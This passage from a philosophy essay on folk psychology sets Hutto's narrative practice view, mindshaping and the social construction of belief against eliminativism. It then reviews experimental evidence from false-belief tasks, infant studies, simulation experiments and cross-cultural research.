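Most philosophers in this debate have pictured the flatmate as an observer who works out Anna's state of mind from her behaviour. Hutto thinks this is neither the usual way nor a good way to find out why people act. When a courier knocks and Anna signs for a parcel, both know what to do, and neither needs to consider what the other believes. People start to look for reasons when someone does something unexpected. If the flatmate finds Anna at the peep-hole at three in the morning, he will want an explanation, but Hutto suggests that guesses are least reliable in such cases.

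The obvious solution is for Anna's flatmate to ask her. Hutto considers this by far the best method, though "hardly foolproof". Anna knows things that her flatmate could not guess, and she can fit her answer to what puzzles him. If he heard the knock too, he may only want to know why she didn't open the door. Hutto therefore regards explaining one's own actions in conversation as the main use of folk psychology, and speculation about a third person as a secondary use that depends on it.

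On this view, the flatmate mainly wants to understand Anna's action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that such explanations are not just predictions made afterwards. Once Anna explains herself, he can see why it made sense to look through the peep-hole, even if he could not have predicted that she would do that rather than shout "Who is it?"

Hutto also retells Sellars's story about Jones to fit this picture. In his version, people already explain in public how they decided what to do. Jones is mostly an attentive listener, who learns what a reason is by hearing many of these explanations and joining in. He does not need a hypothesis about hidden causes. But the people he listens to already talk about their beliefs and desires, whereas Sellars wanted to show how people who had no words for beliefs and desires could have acquired such words. Hutto's version therefore does not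 explain how people first came to think that they had beliefs.

Hutto is right that philosophers have paid too little attention to asking people why they act. But the answers are useful only if people know why they acted. If Carruthers is right about habits, the man grinding coffee in his kitchen will sincerely say that he did it because he wanted coffee, and he will be wrong. Prediction may also be more central than Hutto suggests, since much of the point of asking people what they intend is to know what they will do. When the stranger telephoned Fodor from Arizona, he learned Fodor's plans by asking, and he then went to the airport because he expected Fodor to be there.

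In *Folk psychology without theory or simulation* (2007), Hutto takes it as given that people make sense of actions by citing reasons, and he does not propose a replacement for this practice. In a footnote, he says he does not think anyone can usefully compare it with the promises of a scientific psychology. Eliminativists can agree that people give such explanations while denying that the explanations are true.

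### Whether the child ends up with a theory anyway

Overgaard and Michael (2015) argue in *The Interactive Turn in Social Cognition Research* that Hutto's view risks becoming a version of theory-theory. Real situations always differ in detail from the ones in stories. Suppose a girl who knows about Red Riding Hood sees a classmate take some comics to a friend in hospital. If she has only memorised the story, it won't help her understand her classmate, because it contains no comics or hospital. If she has learned from it that people do what they think will bring about what they want, she can easily understand him or her. But that is a general principle about how mental states produce actions, and theory-theorists have always said that people use such principles.

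Overgaard and Michael add that Hutto's own descriptions support their view. Hutto and Gallagher write that children learn how beliefs and desires behave in relation to one another. This sounds like learning *that* these states are connected in certain ways, not merely learning *how* to do something. Some philosophers doubt that there is ever a sharp difference between the two.

Hutto had already argued that a practice can have a structure without being a theory. Nobody could understand what a chess bishop is without knowing how it moves and what it can capture. Yet chess players do not hold a theory about bishops, because the rules are conventions. He also argued against Lewis's proposal that words like "belief" get their whole meaning from a network of laws. Children understand wanting before they understand believing, and they understand both before they understand reasons.

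The connectionist networks suggest a more direct answer to Overgaard and Michael. The network that learned sixteen propositions had no general rule about cats, yet it judged new sentences about them correctly. A child might similarly apply what she learned from Red Riding Hood to the comics because the cases are alike, without storing a principle that covers both. She would then have a theory on the broad definition that Stich and Nichols use, but she may not have one if a theory has to consist of stored general statements.

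Hutto finds some support for his view in people with autism who worked out explicit rules for understanding others later in life. Some can use these rules to pass false-belief tasks but still find other people hard to understand. Temple Grandin, who is autistic, has compared herself to an anthropologist on Mars. These cases suggest that knowing the rules is not enough for ordinary skill at understanding others. They are weaker evidence against theory-theory, since a tacit theory might work more quickly and smoothly than explicit rules.

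Overgaard and Michael discuss how people identify mental states, not whether those states exist. But their objection would help eliminativists if it succeeded, because the principle that the girl extracted from the story could be false. Even if it fails, the comparison with chess is less reassuring than it might seem. Bishops move diagonally because the players accept a rule that they do, but people don't act on beliefs and desires just because everyone accepts that they do, at least not in any obvious way. A child who learns to explain actions by beliefs and desires has therefore learned a claim about people that might be false.

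### Ratcliffe's doubt that there is anything to explain

Unlike Overgaard and Michael, who defend mainstream research and think Hutto has not offered a real alternative to it, Matthew Ratcliffe rejects the mainstream view and thinks Hutto has kept too many of its assumptions. In *'Folk psychology' is not folk psychology* (2006), Ratcliffe argues that people understand one another by interacting, and seldom, if ever, by assigning beliefs and desires. Drivers on a busy road, for example, expect one another to keep to the correct side because that is what drivers are supposed to do, and they hardly need to think about what anyone believes.

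In *Rethinking Commonsense Psychology* (2007), Ratcliffe concludes that philosophers invented folk psychology as they describe it. He argues that people use the word "belief" in too many ways for it to name a single kind of state. He also denies that people ordinarily make the sharp distinction philosophers make between states like belief and states like desire. Trust, for instance, seems to be partly an opinion about someone and partly a willingness to rely on her.

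Ratcliffe says that folk psychology is "not strictly speaking false", because it is a misleading abstraction from social life. Hutto, reviewing the book, calls the Churchlands "weak" eliminativists compared with Ratcliffe, since they think that people use a very bad theory and he thinks that people use no such theory. If Ratcliffe is right, Churchland has refuted a theory that philosophers invented, and the refutation does not affect Anna's flatmate. But those who defend beliefs and desires against Churchland would be defending the same theory.

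In the abstract of *Limited engagements and narrative extensions*, Hutto says that he answers two of Ratcliffe's objections to the narrative practice hypothesis. The first is that there is no well-defined competence in giving reasons for the hypothesis to explain. The second is that stories do not display the structures that children need to learn from them, which is close to what Tollefsen found in the books on her shelf. Ratcliffe was not persuaded. In *There are no Folk Psychological Narratives* (2009), he calls Hutto's hypothesis a step in the right direction but says that it keeps some unhelpful orthodox assumptions.

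In his review, Hutto agrees with Ratcliffe that people usually get by in everyday life without attributing beliefs, and that they use the word "belief" loosely. Someone who says that a dog believes the cat is up the tree is pointing out what the dog is reacting to, not describing its thoughts exactly. But Hutto thinks that explaining actions by reasons is still a recognisable part of a larger practice. He defends a minimal conception of it, on which a belief is how someone takes things to be, a desire gives her a goal, and people often make sense of an action by citing both. He argues that someone can accept this without holding that beliefs are representations inside the head.

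Hutto has the stronger argument. People who have never read philosophy say things like "She thought someone was knocking", and they know what follows if she didn't. Ratcliffe may be right that they say such things less often than philosophers suppose. But the more minimal Hutto's conception is, the less we can learn from it about what moved the person to act. The man who helped his aunt to die could have acted from pity or from greed. Either motive would make his act intelligible, so the court cannot decide between them using a conception that leaves out causes.

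### Holding people to what they say

Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki agree with Hutto that philosophers have exaggerated the importance of prediction, but they emphasise a different activity, usually called mindshaping. As Peters (2018) summarises their view in *The complementarity of mindshaping and mindreading*, people attribute beliefs and desires mainly to mould one another's minds and behaviour, which makes coordination easier.

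McGeer also uses chess as a model. If your opponent moves a rook diagonally, you tell her she can't do that, rather than trying to discover what unusual rule she is following. McGeer (2015) argues in *Mind-making practices* that we treat one another's thoughts similarly. When someone believes something against all the evidence, we ask how she could believe it and expect her to defend the belief or give it up. There are norms about what to believe on the evidence, what it is appropriate to want, and what to do given one's beliefs and desires. Children learn to follow these norms and to correct others who break them.

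A promise shows how this works. Suppose Anna promises her flatmate that she will always check who is at the door before opening it. He now attributes that intention to her, and he relies on it when he goes out and leaves his laptop in the hall. If he comes home to find that she has let in a stranger without looking, he reminds her that she promised, rather than merely noting that his prediction failed. She may apologise, or explain that she was expecting the plumber, but she can't just say that he has learned something new about her. Because she knows he will complain, she is more likely to check next time, so by attributing the intention to her he helps to make it true that she has it.

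People are also answerable for the beliefs they say they hold. If Anna tells her friends that she believes flying is wrong and then books a weekend flight to Rome, they will probably call her a hypocrite. She can avoid this by cancelling the flight, giving a good excuse, or admitting that she doesn't really believe flying is wrong.

McGeer uses this idea to explain why we normally take people's word about their own minds. If someone asks Anna whether she really believes that flying is wrong, she will think about flying, much as Gordon's readers think about Neptune. McGeer says that Anna then makes up her mind, or confirms how she had already made it up, and expresses the result. On this account, Anna speaks with authority because she made up her own mind, not because she has a special view of something inside her. In Sellars's story, by contrast, Dick learns to report episodes that were going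 on anyway.

In *Enculturating folk-psychologists*, McGeer argues that successful mindreading is largely a result of successful mindshaping, through which people train one another to be predictable. She adds that adults still depend on other people to keep up the skill. Zawidzki argues that mindreading would be hopeless without mindshaping, which makes people's minds alike through shared training. In *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?*, Pierre Jacob explains why Zawidzki thinks beliefs are so hard to understand fully. For example, Sally may believe that Cicero was tall without believing that Tully was, because she doesn't know that they are the same man. Beliefs also affect behaviour only in combination with other beliefs and desires, so many combinations could explain any one action.

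McGeer offers some evidence from autism. Philosophers often mention that autistic people have trouble understanding others, but she points out that other people have just as much trouble understanding autistic people. She thinks this is hard to explain if we understand people simply by detecting their mental states, but easy if understanding depends on both sides having learned the same norms. Simulationists can explain it too, though, because someone who uses his own mind as a model should have trouble understanding any mind that differs from his.

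McGeer must also explain how people understand animals, which never learned these norms. For example, people can see that a squirrel runs up a tree because it fears a barking dog. She replies that any creature flexible enough to survive has to behave more or less rationally, whether or not it holds itself to any standard. This is plausible, but it means that some of our success in explaining behaviour doesn't come from mindshaping.

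Regulation and description also depend on each other. The flatmate can't complain about a broken promise unless he correctly understands what Anna promised, and her friends can't accuse her of hypocrisy without some view about what she thinks. So people's use of attributions to influence one another does not show that the attributions are neither true nor false. McGeer applies her view to self-knowledge and responsibility rather than to eliminativism. Her view does seem to imply that the success of everyday predictions is weaker evidence for a commonsense theory of inner causes than Fodor thought, since some predictions may succeed only because people do what others have taught them to do.

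### Beliefs that are real as money is real

If people shape one another to fit their idea of a believer, they may help create the states they talk about. In *Mindshaping and Constructing Kinds*, a chapter for *The Routledge Handbook of Mindshaping*, Westfall argues that anyone who accepts mindshaping should think that beliefs and desires are socially constructed. His claim allows that they are real. Money, for example, is real even though it exists only because of how people think and act, and lacking it can keep someone from paying the rent.

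Westfall relies on Ron Mallon's account of how social categories come to matter. According to Mallon, a social role exists when two conditions hold:

1. People have a word or idea that picks out a category of people, and they associate certain beliefs and evaluations with it.
2. Many or all of these beliefs and evaluations are common knowledge in the community.

Many social roles make little difference to anyone. But sometimes people treat those in a role differently, and those in the role change their behaviour in response. They become more distinctive, so the category explains more about them, and others have more reason to use it. In an example Westfall quotes from Devin Sanchez Curry, Kyra wants to be a great military strategist and believes that great strategists look stern, so she and others like her practise looking stern. This makes them calmer in general. People then come to think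 of strategists as calm, and the next generation of ambitious officers works on controlling its temper.

Westfall applies the same account to what he calls psychological roles, which are filled by states of mind rather than people. Everyone has roughly the same idea of what goes with believing something, and knows that others have it too: you say it when asked, you act on it, and you give it up if the evidence turns against it. People reward those who conform and criticise those who do not, as Anna's friends did when she booked her flight. As a result, people's states of mind come to fit the idea more closely, and talk of beliefs explains more of what they do.

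Evan Westra, whom Westfall discusses, thinks this may have produced two kinds of belief. People expect ordinary beliefs to follow the evidence. But they profess other beliefs to show which group they belong to, and its members punish anyone who professes such a belief without living by it. Even if the brain treats both kinds alike, Westra thinks these pressures can make the group beliefs a distinct social kind.

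Something similar may be true of memory. Some researchers think that people use a single brain system to remember the past and to imagine things. Children also learn from adults what to count as a memory, often by talking over shared experiences. The distinction matters when we want to know whether someone saw an accident herself or only heard about it. Westfall therefore argues that remembering and imagining could be different kinds even if neuroscientists found no line between them.

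It also doesn't follow that people have whatever mental states they say they have. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett holds that people are sad because they categorise their own feelings as sadness, which seems to mean that they can't be mistaken about it. Westfall prefers the view that a society sets the standards for sadness and individuals can misjudge whether something meets them, just as a shopkeeper can mistake a forged banknote for money.

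Westfall is more explicit about eliminativism than Hutto or McGeer. He thinks his view is compatible with Fodor's, Dennett's and even Churchland's. Churchland expected neuroscientists to find nothing like beliefs in the brain, but Westfall replies that money is also very unlike the things it consists of. A chemist would find nothing monetary in paper and ink, but that does not show that there is no money. Beliefs could likewise exist in a society of people whose brains contain nothing resembling beliefs.

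Mallon explains construction in terms of what people believe and know. Paper, for example, can become money because people already have attitudes towards it. But if people need beliefs to construct beliefs, it is hard to see how the process could start. Westfall mentions a version of this worry, that a mature neuroscience might do away with notions like common knowledge. He says we will have to wait and see, but he is hopeful. A neuroscience that replaced folk psychology would have to explain what folk psychology now explains, including whatever makes social construction possible.

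That may be right, but for now it is only a hope. Westfall's argument better explains how a practice changes beliefs that people already have than how it could create the first ones. The more modest claim is still interesting, because it means what beliefs are like depends partly on what people expect of one another. But it is not a reply to an eliminativist who denies that there were any beliefs to begin with.

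Westfall also worries that his view may imply that too many categories are real. People classify one another by star sign and by which house they would join at Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books, and some of them act to fit their category. If someone keeps hearing that she is a typical Libra, she may become more like one. Westfall leaves open whether such categories should count as real in the way he thinks beliefs are.

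### How a practice can fail

Giving reasons might be open to refutation even if it is a practice and not a theory. No experiment could refute chess, but some practices rest on claims about the world, and those claims can be false.

Witch trials were a practice that depended on a false belief. They had charges, witnesses, confessions and sentences, and people could learn to take part without being able to state any general theory of magic. But every conviction presupposed that the accused could harm people or crops by supernatural means. Nobody could, so every such verdict was false, however carefully the court followed its procedures. The eliminativists' comparison with witches therefore works just as well if folk psychology is a practice.

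Social construction would not have made the verdicts true. "Witch" probably met both of Mallon's conditions in many villages, and the label had terrible effects on the people who received it. Some may even have come to behave as their neighbours expected. People can create a role by treating one another as if it existed, but shared expectations could not have given anyone the power to spoil a harvest, because that power was supposed to work whatever anyone thought. Likewise, a woman may become more like a typical Libra because people call her one, but her date of birth still has no influence of the kind astrologers suppose.

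Parts of folk psychology seem to differ in this respect. Anna's promise is much like money. It exists because she said certain words to someone who understood them, in a community where such words are binding. A scan of her brain might suggest that she never meant to keep the promise, but it could not show that she didn't make it. When her flatmate says that she went to the door because she thought someone was knocking, he seems to be making a different kind of claim. Something brought her to the door, and his explanation is not correct just because everyone in the house accepts it. Hutto would say that, on his minimal conception, the explanation presupposes nothing about representations in her head. But it does presuppose that the thought made some difference to what she did.

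A practice can also be harmful without resting on anything false. McGeer notes that the norms people use to regulate one another's minds include some about gender and race that may be unjust. People who expect women not to be angry, for example, may have good reason to change that expectation without having discovered that anger doesn't exist.

Finally, people can stop taking part. Westfall observes that hardly anyone now explains a person's character by an excess of yellow bile, as doctors once did. That practice declined along with a false theory of the body, but a practice can also end without anyone discovering a mistake. The French stopped paying with francs in 2002 because they had adopted the euro, not because they had discovered that francs didn't exist. They still owned everything they had bought with francs. If people stopped talking about beliefs for a similar reason, it would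 still be true that Anna once went to the door because she thought someone was knocking. But if they stopped because they had discovered that there are no beliefs, as courts stopped convicting people of witchcraft because there are no witches, that explanation of what Anna did would never have been true.

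## What experiments show about how people understand one another

Theory-theorists, simulationists and Hutto disagree partly about matters of fact, which experiments can help to settle. If Anna's flatmate applies a theory, he should make mistakes where the theory is wrong or has gaps. If he simulates her, he should make mistakes where her mind works differently from his, or where he has imagined her situation wrongly. If he learned to explain actions from stories and conversation, people who grew up with less of either should be worse at it. Psychologists have collected a great deal of evidence since the early 1980s, but most wanted to know when children acquire the ability rather than what it consists of, so few results clearly favour one account.

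### Maxi's chocolate

Psychologists began to use false-belief tasks because a child can pass easier tests without considering what anyone else believes. If Anna and her flatmate both know that the milk is in the fridge, he can predict where she will look for it just by thinking about where it is. Gordon calls this strategy total projection. As Davies explains, it fails in a false-belief task because the child knows something that the other person doesn't.

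In *Beliefs about Beliefs*, Wimmer and Perner (1983) tested children between three and nine. In their best-known story, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The children had to say where Maxi would look for it when he came back. They heard two stories of this kind. No child under four answered correctly for both, compared with 57 per cent of those between four and six and 86 per cent of those between six and nine. Forgetting explained only about a fifth of the middle group's mistakes.

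The stories then continued, with Maxi wanting either to tell a friend where the chocolate is or to mislead a rival. To mislead the rival, he has to name a place he believes is wrong, though the chocolate is now actually there. Children who had said that Maxi would look in the cupboard got this right 85 per cent of the time, so they were evidently not just naming the first place they had heard about.

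By the 1990s some psychologists suspected that the false-belief task, in which children say where Maxi will look for chocolate that was moved while he was away, was needlessly hard, and that three-year-olds already understood false beliefs. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) combined 178 studies, with 591 groups of children or versions of the task. Age, country and four features of the task, such as whether someone moved the object as a deliberate trick, together accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in results. But in every country and with every version, children went from doing worse than chance to better than chance as they got older. The youngest children were usually wrong because they expected Maxi to look where the chocolate really was, whereas children who were merely confused would have guessed and been right about half the time.

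Three-year-olds know enough about minds to tell a dog from a thought about a dog, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's concept of belief itself changes in the preschool years. Those who think that children revise their theories like scientists had predicted this change. The conclusion counts against the view that children have the concept from the start and fail the tests only because the tests are difficult, but it is compatible with an innate mechanism that matures at about four.

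Simulationists can explain the same results. Harris thought older children have more flexible imaginations and can pretend to be in a situation that conflicts with what they know. Hutto can say that four-year-olds have learned something about belief but may not yet understand reasons. Davies judged in 1994 that theory-theorists and simulationists both had acceptable explanations of the false-belief results, and the larger body of data now available has not changed that.

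A variant of the task is slightly more informative. The experimenter shows a child a crayon box, lets her find sweets in it, and asks what she thought was inside before she opened it. If children learn about beliefs by introspection, as Goldman holds, they should find this easier than a question about someone else's belief. Wellman and colleagues found that they do about equally well on both. Theory-theorists would expect this result, and it is consistent with Gordon's view that people hardly need to look inward. Goldman could reply that the question is about a past belief, and that a child might know what she thinks now without remembering what she thought a minute ago.

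### A third box

Passing the usual task may require less than it seems to. William Fabricius and his colleagues added a third box to the story (Medical Xpress, 2021). Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue box, his mother moves it to a green one, and nobody uses the red one. Young children said half the time that Maxi would look in the blue box and half the time that he would look in the red one.

Fabricius thinks these children reason that Maxi didn't see the chocolate move, so he doesn't know where it is, so he will look in the wrong place. With only two boxes, there is only one wrong place, so the child gives the right answer without considering what Maxi believes. If so, many four- and five-year-olds who pass the usual task don't yet understand false beliefs.

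Choosing the red box is also better evidence about the method children use than most results from the two-box task. A child who pretended to be Maxi would have no reason to choose it, since she would remember leaving her chocolate in the blue one. But the choice makes sense if she relies on the general principle that people who don't know something get it wrong. That principle is false, because ignorant people often guess correctly. So these children seem at first to have a small, mistaken theory. Simulationists could answer that children start to simulate only later.

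### Autism and pretending

In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave a false-belief task to autistic children. Nichols, Stich and colleagues report in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation* that only 20 per cent passed, against 86 per cent of a comparison group of children with Down syndrome, although the autistic group's average IQ was 82.

Gordon and Goldman took this as support for simulation, since simulation requires pretence and autistic children typically engage in little pretend play. Leslie attributed both difficulties to a fault in a mechanism for representing attitudes such as pretending and believing. He also pointed out that ordinary two-year-olds can already share a game of pretend and follow what the other person is pretending. If pretending were enough for understanding beliefs, they should pass the task at that age instead of two years later. Harris would again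 answer that their imaginations are not yet flexible enough.

Later research has made the original finding less useful to either side. Zimmer notes in a doctoral dissertation reviewing this research that in every study some autistic children passed, and that in several studies autistic adults answered direct questions about mental states as well as other adults did. They still found everyday social life difficult. Researchers have also failed to replicate some of the best-known results.

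### What infants expect

In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported, to great surprise, that infants of 15 months seemed to understand false beliefs. The University of Illinois' *Bright Babies* (2005) describes the set-up. Each of 56 infants sat on a parent's lap, facing an actor across a table with a toy slice of watermelon and two boxes of different colours. The actor hid the toy in one box. In some versions, the toy then moved to the other box without her seeing. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect, and these infants looked longer when the actor reached for the box where she shouldn't have believed the toy was.

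If infants this young attribute beliefs, they can hardly have learned to do so from stories, and they have had little time to collect evidence as scientists do. The findings therefore encouraged theorists who favour an innate module. But the infants could have formed the same expectations by using a simple rule, such as "people reach for things where they last saw them".

A second method records where toddlers look just before someone acts. Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported in 2007 that 25-month-olds looked towards the place where an actor would reach if she acted on her false belief. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) reports two failed attempts to repeat this, with 48 children and then with 78. Two of the original researchers took part in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate,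 Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021), which used the original films with 160 toddlers. Even when the toddlers didn't need to consider the actor's belief, only about half looked to the right place. The method therefore failed to measure what toddlers expect, so it can't show whether they understand false beliefs.

The largest attempt so far is ManyBabies 2, a collaboration between many laboratories. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) report its results in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*. They first tested something simpler than false belief. Participants watched an animated game of hide-and-seek in which the chaser either knew or did not know where the other character was hiding. The 703 adults looked ahead to the hiding place when the chaser knew where it was, but showed no preference for it when he didn't.

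The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, looked ahead to the true hiding place whether or not the chaser knew where it was, but they did so more when the chaser did not know. Nobody had predicted this. If the toddlers had assumed that the chaser knew what they knew, the results should have been the same in both cases. Zimmer, who worked on the study, suspects that the films were too demanding or that differences in their timing affected the results, since other research suggests that children of this age can tell who knows what.

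Some findings with other methods are more favourable. In *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (2022), 118 infants aged 15 months watched a character who wanted a toy and two helpers who each opened a box. When the toys had changed places without the helpers seeing, the infants preferred the helper who opened the box that used to hold the wanted toy. They apparently gave her credit for trying to help, even though she failed. Varga reports in a 2025 thesis that infants looked longer when someone went to check an object's location despite already knowing it.

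Younger infants may even confuse another person's view with their own. The 2025 study *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* used the size of infants' pupils as a sign of surprise. Infants remembered where an object was at 18 months regardless of what the person they were watching believed, but at nine months that person's belief could distort their memory. An infant who makes this mistake has in a way adopted the other person's point of view without yet attributing it to that person.

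Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) propose that children come to understand belief in two steps. Toddlers dealing with a misinformed person can respond appropriately, for instance by pointing to where an object really is. Children can step back, judge that the person has a false belief, and predict what she will do only when they reach preschool age. This fits well with Hutto's view that infants respond to people long before they explain them. But the proposal is meant to explain success in both infants and preschoolers, and some of the infant evidence is now in doubt.

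### The price of a lottery ticket

A correct prediction seldom reveals how someone made it, so in 1992 Stich and Nichols proposed studying mistakes. If the flatmate simulates Anna and mispredicts what she will do, either his own decision-making differs from hers or he gave it the wrong pretend beliefs and desires. If experimenters can rule out both and he still makes the mistake, he wasn't simulating. Theory-theorists can easily explain the same mistake, since his theory may lack information about what moved her.

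Stich and Nichols took their example from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who sold one-dollar tickets for a football lottery in an office in the 1970s. Some people chose their ticket and others were handed one. A few days later, Langer offered to buy the tickets back. People who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for the others. When Stich and Nichols described the experiment to students, the students predicted no significant difference.

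Harris and Goldman replied that the students had the wrong inputs. Each of Langer's buyers knew only his own situation and had owned his ticket for days. The students heard about both groups at once and made their predictions within a minute or two. Stich and Nichols accepted the criticism and designed a better experiment with two colleagues.

This time 30 people judged whether sentences were grammatical. As a reward, they were either given a ticket for a $30 lottery or allowed to choose one. About five minutes later, the experimenter asked what price they would sell it for. Those given a ticket asked for $1.60 on average, and those who chose one asked for $6.29. Other people from the same population then watched a film of one person doing this; 38 saw him choose a ticket and 39 saw him receive one. Their predicted prices averaged $7.82 and $9.37 respectively, so if anything they expected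 choice to lower the price. After the researchers discarded predictions above $15, the averages were $4.62 with a choice and $3.47 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. Nichols and colleagues argued that the observers had everything they would need to simulate the person in the film, but still predicted wrongly.

The argument requires that choosing a ticket really raises the price. Kühberger, Perner and colleagues (1995), in *Choice or No Choice*, tried and failed four times to produce the effect. They concluded that it depends on some unknown combination of circumstances, which makes it a poor standard for judging simulation.

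Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, answered that the effect need not be easy to repeat. It might depend on culture, for example, since they had tested Americans and Kühberger's group had presumably tested Austrians. Whatever the circumstances were, the observers saw them on film, so if they were simulating, they should have predicted the prices people in those circumstances actually asked.

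This answer is less convincing because the prices may not have been typical. Each group had only 15 people, so part of the large difference may have been luck, which a simulator shouldn't be expected to reproduce. The observers' trimmed predictions also leaned in the right direction, and a study of this size could easily miss a real but modest difference.

It is also unclear what the observers would have had to imagine. Langer thought that people who choose a ticket feel more in control and so expect to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that people who choose a ticket may just be more reluctant to part with it, without thinking it more likely to win. Someone watching a film may not feel that reluctance, even if he remembers well who chose what.

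### Mugs and stockings

Nichols and colleagues had a second example, which avoids some of these problems. George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler showed students a mug with their university's crest and asked about half of them to imagine owning it and predict the price at which they would sell it. Then everyone received a mug and could actually sell it. In one group the average predicted price was $3.73, but the same people then asked for $5.40. Students who had made no prediction asked for $6.46. People value a thing more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect.

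These students were predicting their own decisions, so a difference between their minds and the seller's can't explain their mistake. A simulationist has to say that imagining you own a mug doesn't make you attached to it the way owning one does. Nichols and colleagues think this makes pretence too unreliable to explain people's everyday success at predicting one another. A simulationist might reply that mistakes about prices hardly matter in most of daily life, where people need to know whether Anna will open the door, not how much she wants for a mug.

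The mistake suggests that simulation works worse for feelings that depend on being in a situation than for plain reasoning from beliefs and desires.

Theory-theorists explain the mistake by saying that common sense contains no information about the endowment effect. That may be true, but if people had predicted correctly, theory-theorists could just as easily have said that common sense does contain this information. Until someone says in advance what the tacit theory contains, these experiments test theory-theory much less severely than they test simulation theory.

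The third example began with a study, described by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, that asked shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. Critics of simulation thought that people could not predict this preference. In *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, Kühberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006) found that the preference appears only when the objects are arranged in a particular way in space, and that people predict it correctly if they get enough help imagining the situation. The researchers count this in favour of simulation.

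Other mistakes are easier to explain if people do use their own minds as models. Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein reported in 2003 that people who had just exercised at a gym were more likely than people about to exercise to say that lost hikers would suffer more from thirst than from hunger. Their own thirst seems to have influenced their predictions. A theory-theorist could say that thirsty people merely think of thirst sooner, but a simulationist would have expected the result.

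Heal (2009), in *Simulation and Cognitive Penetrability*, denies that the test can decide the matter. She rejects the claim by Nichols and colleagues that if people's knowledge of psychology affects their predictions, those predictions must come from a body of information. In her view, simulation means following thoughts that bear on one another, and the pull of the stockings on the right isn't such a thought. The lottery and mug results therefore don't count against her version of simulation, but some other method has to explain such cases.

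### Samoa, China and Iran

If an innate mechanism matures on its own schedule, children everywhere should pass false-belief tasks at about the same age. If children learn from evidence or from conversation, the age should vary with what they see and hear. Simulation theory makes no firm prediction, since children might differ in how much practice they get at imagining other people's situations.

Callaghan, Rochat and colleagues (2005), in *Synchrony in the Onset of Mental-State Reasoning*, gave a false-belief task to children in Canada, India, Peru, Samoa and Thailand and found that most passed by the age of five. But Mayer and Träuble (2013), in *Synchrony in the Onset of Mental State Understanding across Cultures?*, tested more than 300 children in Samoa and found that most passed only from about the age of eight. About a third of those between ten and thirteen still failed.

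Anthropologists report that Samoans, like people in several other Pacific societies, consider it improper or pointless to speculate about what is in someone else's mind. Children there may hear few explanations in terms of beliefs, which would support Hutto. Another possibility is that they understand false beliefs well but are reluctant to tell a stranger what Maxi thinks. The two Samoan results conflict, so neither supports a firm conclusion.

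The order in which children learn things is more informative than the age at which they learn them, because it is harder to explain by shyness or unfamiliar tests. To test whether a child understands that people's beliefs can differ, researchers ask the child to guess whether a cat is hiding in the bushes or the garage, say that a girl thinks the opposite, and ask where the girl will look. To test whether the child understands that people can lack knowledge, they let the child find a toy in a drawer and ask whether someone who has never looked inside knows what is there. American and Australian children usually master the belief task first. *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Understandings in Chinese Children* (Wellman, Fang and colleagues, 2006) found that children in Beijing master the knowledge task first.

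*Culture and the Sequence of Steps in Theory of Mind Development* (Shahaeian, Peterson and colleagues, 2011) compared 135 Iranian and Australian children aged three to six. The Iranian children, like Chinese children, came to understand that people can differ in what they know before they understood that people can differ in their opinions, although neither group was ahead overall. The researchers suggest that Iranian families put more emphasis on acquiring knowledge and respecting elders, and less on forming one's own opinions. A child who often hears about who knows what, and seldom hears people disagree, would naturally learn about knowledge first.

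This counts against a module that develops in a fixed order regardless of experience. It fits both the view that children revise a theory in response to evidence and the view that they learn a practice from adults. These two views are hard to separate here because children's evidence about minds is largely what adults say and do.

### Teaching children about minds

Children whose parents talk more about thinking and wanting tend to do better on false-belief tasks. This doesn't show that the talk helps, because these parents may also differ from others in many other ways, and a child interested in minds may start more of the conversations. Researchers have therefore tried teaching some children and not others.

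In *The Role of Language in the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Lohmann and Tomasello (2003) trained 138 three-year-olds. Some saw deceptive objects, such as a pen that looked like a flower, while an adult talked with them about what they had thought each object was and what it really was. These children's understanding of false beliefs improved most when the adult also used sentences with "that" clauses. Children who saw the same objects without such talk did not improve. Training in "that" clauses helped a little even without deceptive objects.

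*Training Children's Theory-of-Mind* (Hofmann, Doan and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of 45 controlled experiments involving 1,529 children. On average, training raised children's scores by about three quarters of a standard deviation, a substantial effect. But the children often practised on tasks much like the final test, so an improved score may not mean they understood their friends any better.

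In Peskin and Astington's (2004) study, *The Effects of Adding Metacognitive Language to Story Texts*, kindergarten children heard many picture books over four weeks. One group heard versions with added words such as "think", "know" and "guess", while the other heard versions with the same pictures and plots but without those words. The first group used such words more often afterwards, but, surprisingly, the second became better at explaining why someone with a false belief acted as she did.

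The researchers suggest that children learn more when they have to work out for themselves what a character thinks. This supports Hutto against Tollefsen, since children may learn about beliefs from books that don't mention beliefs. It gives less support to his suggestion that children find the pattern of beliefs and desires in the words they hear. A theory-theorist could say that the second group formed hypotheses about the characters, and a simulationist could say that the children imagined being the characters.

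The training results make it fairly clear that conversation matters, but not what children gain from it. They could gain evidence for a theory, practice in simulation, or norms for giving reasons. To come closer to separating these accounts, an experiment could give three groups of children the same amount of talk, but devote it to general rules in one group, imagining in another and stories in the third.

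### More than one method

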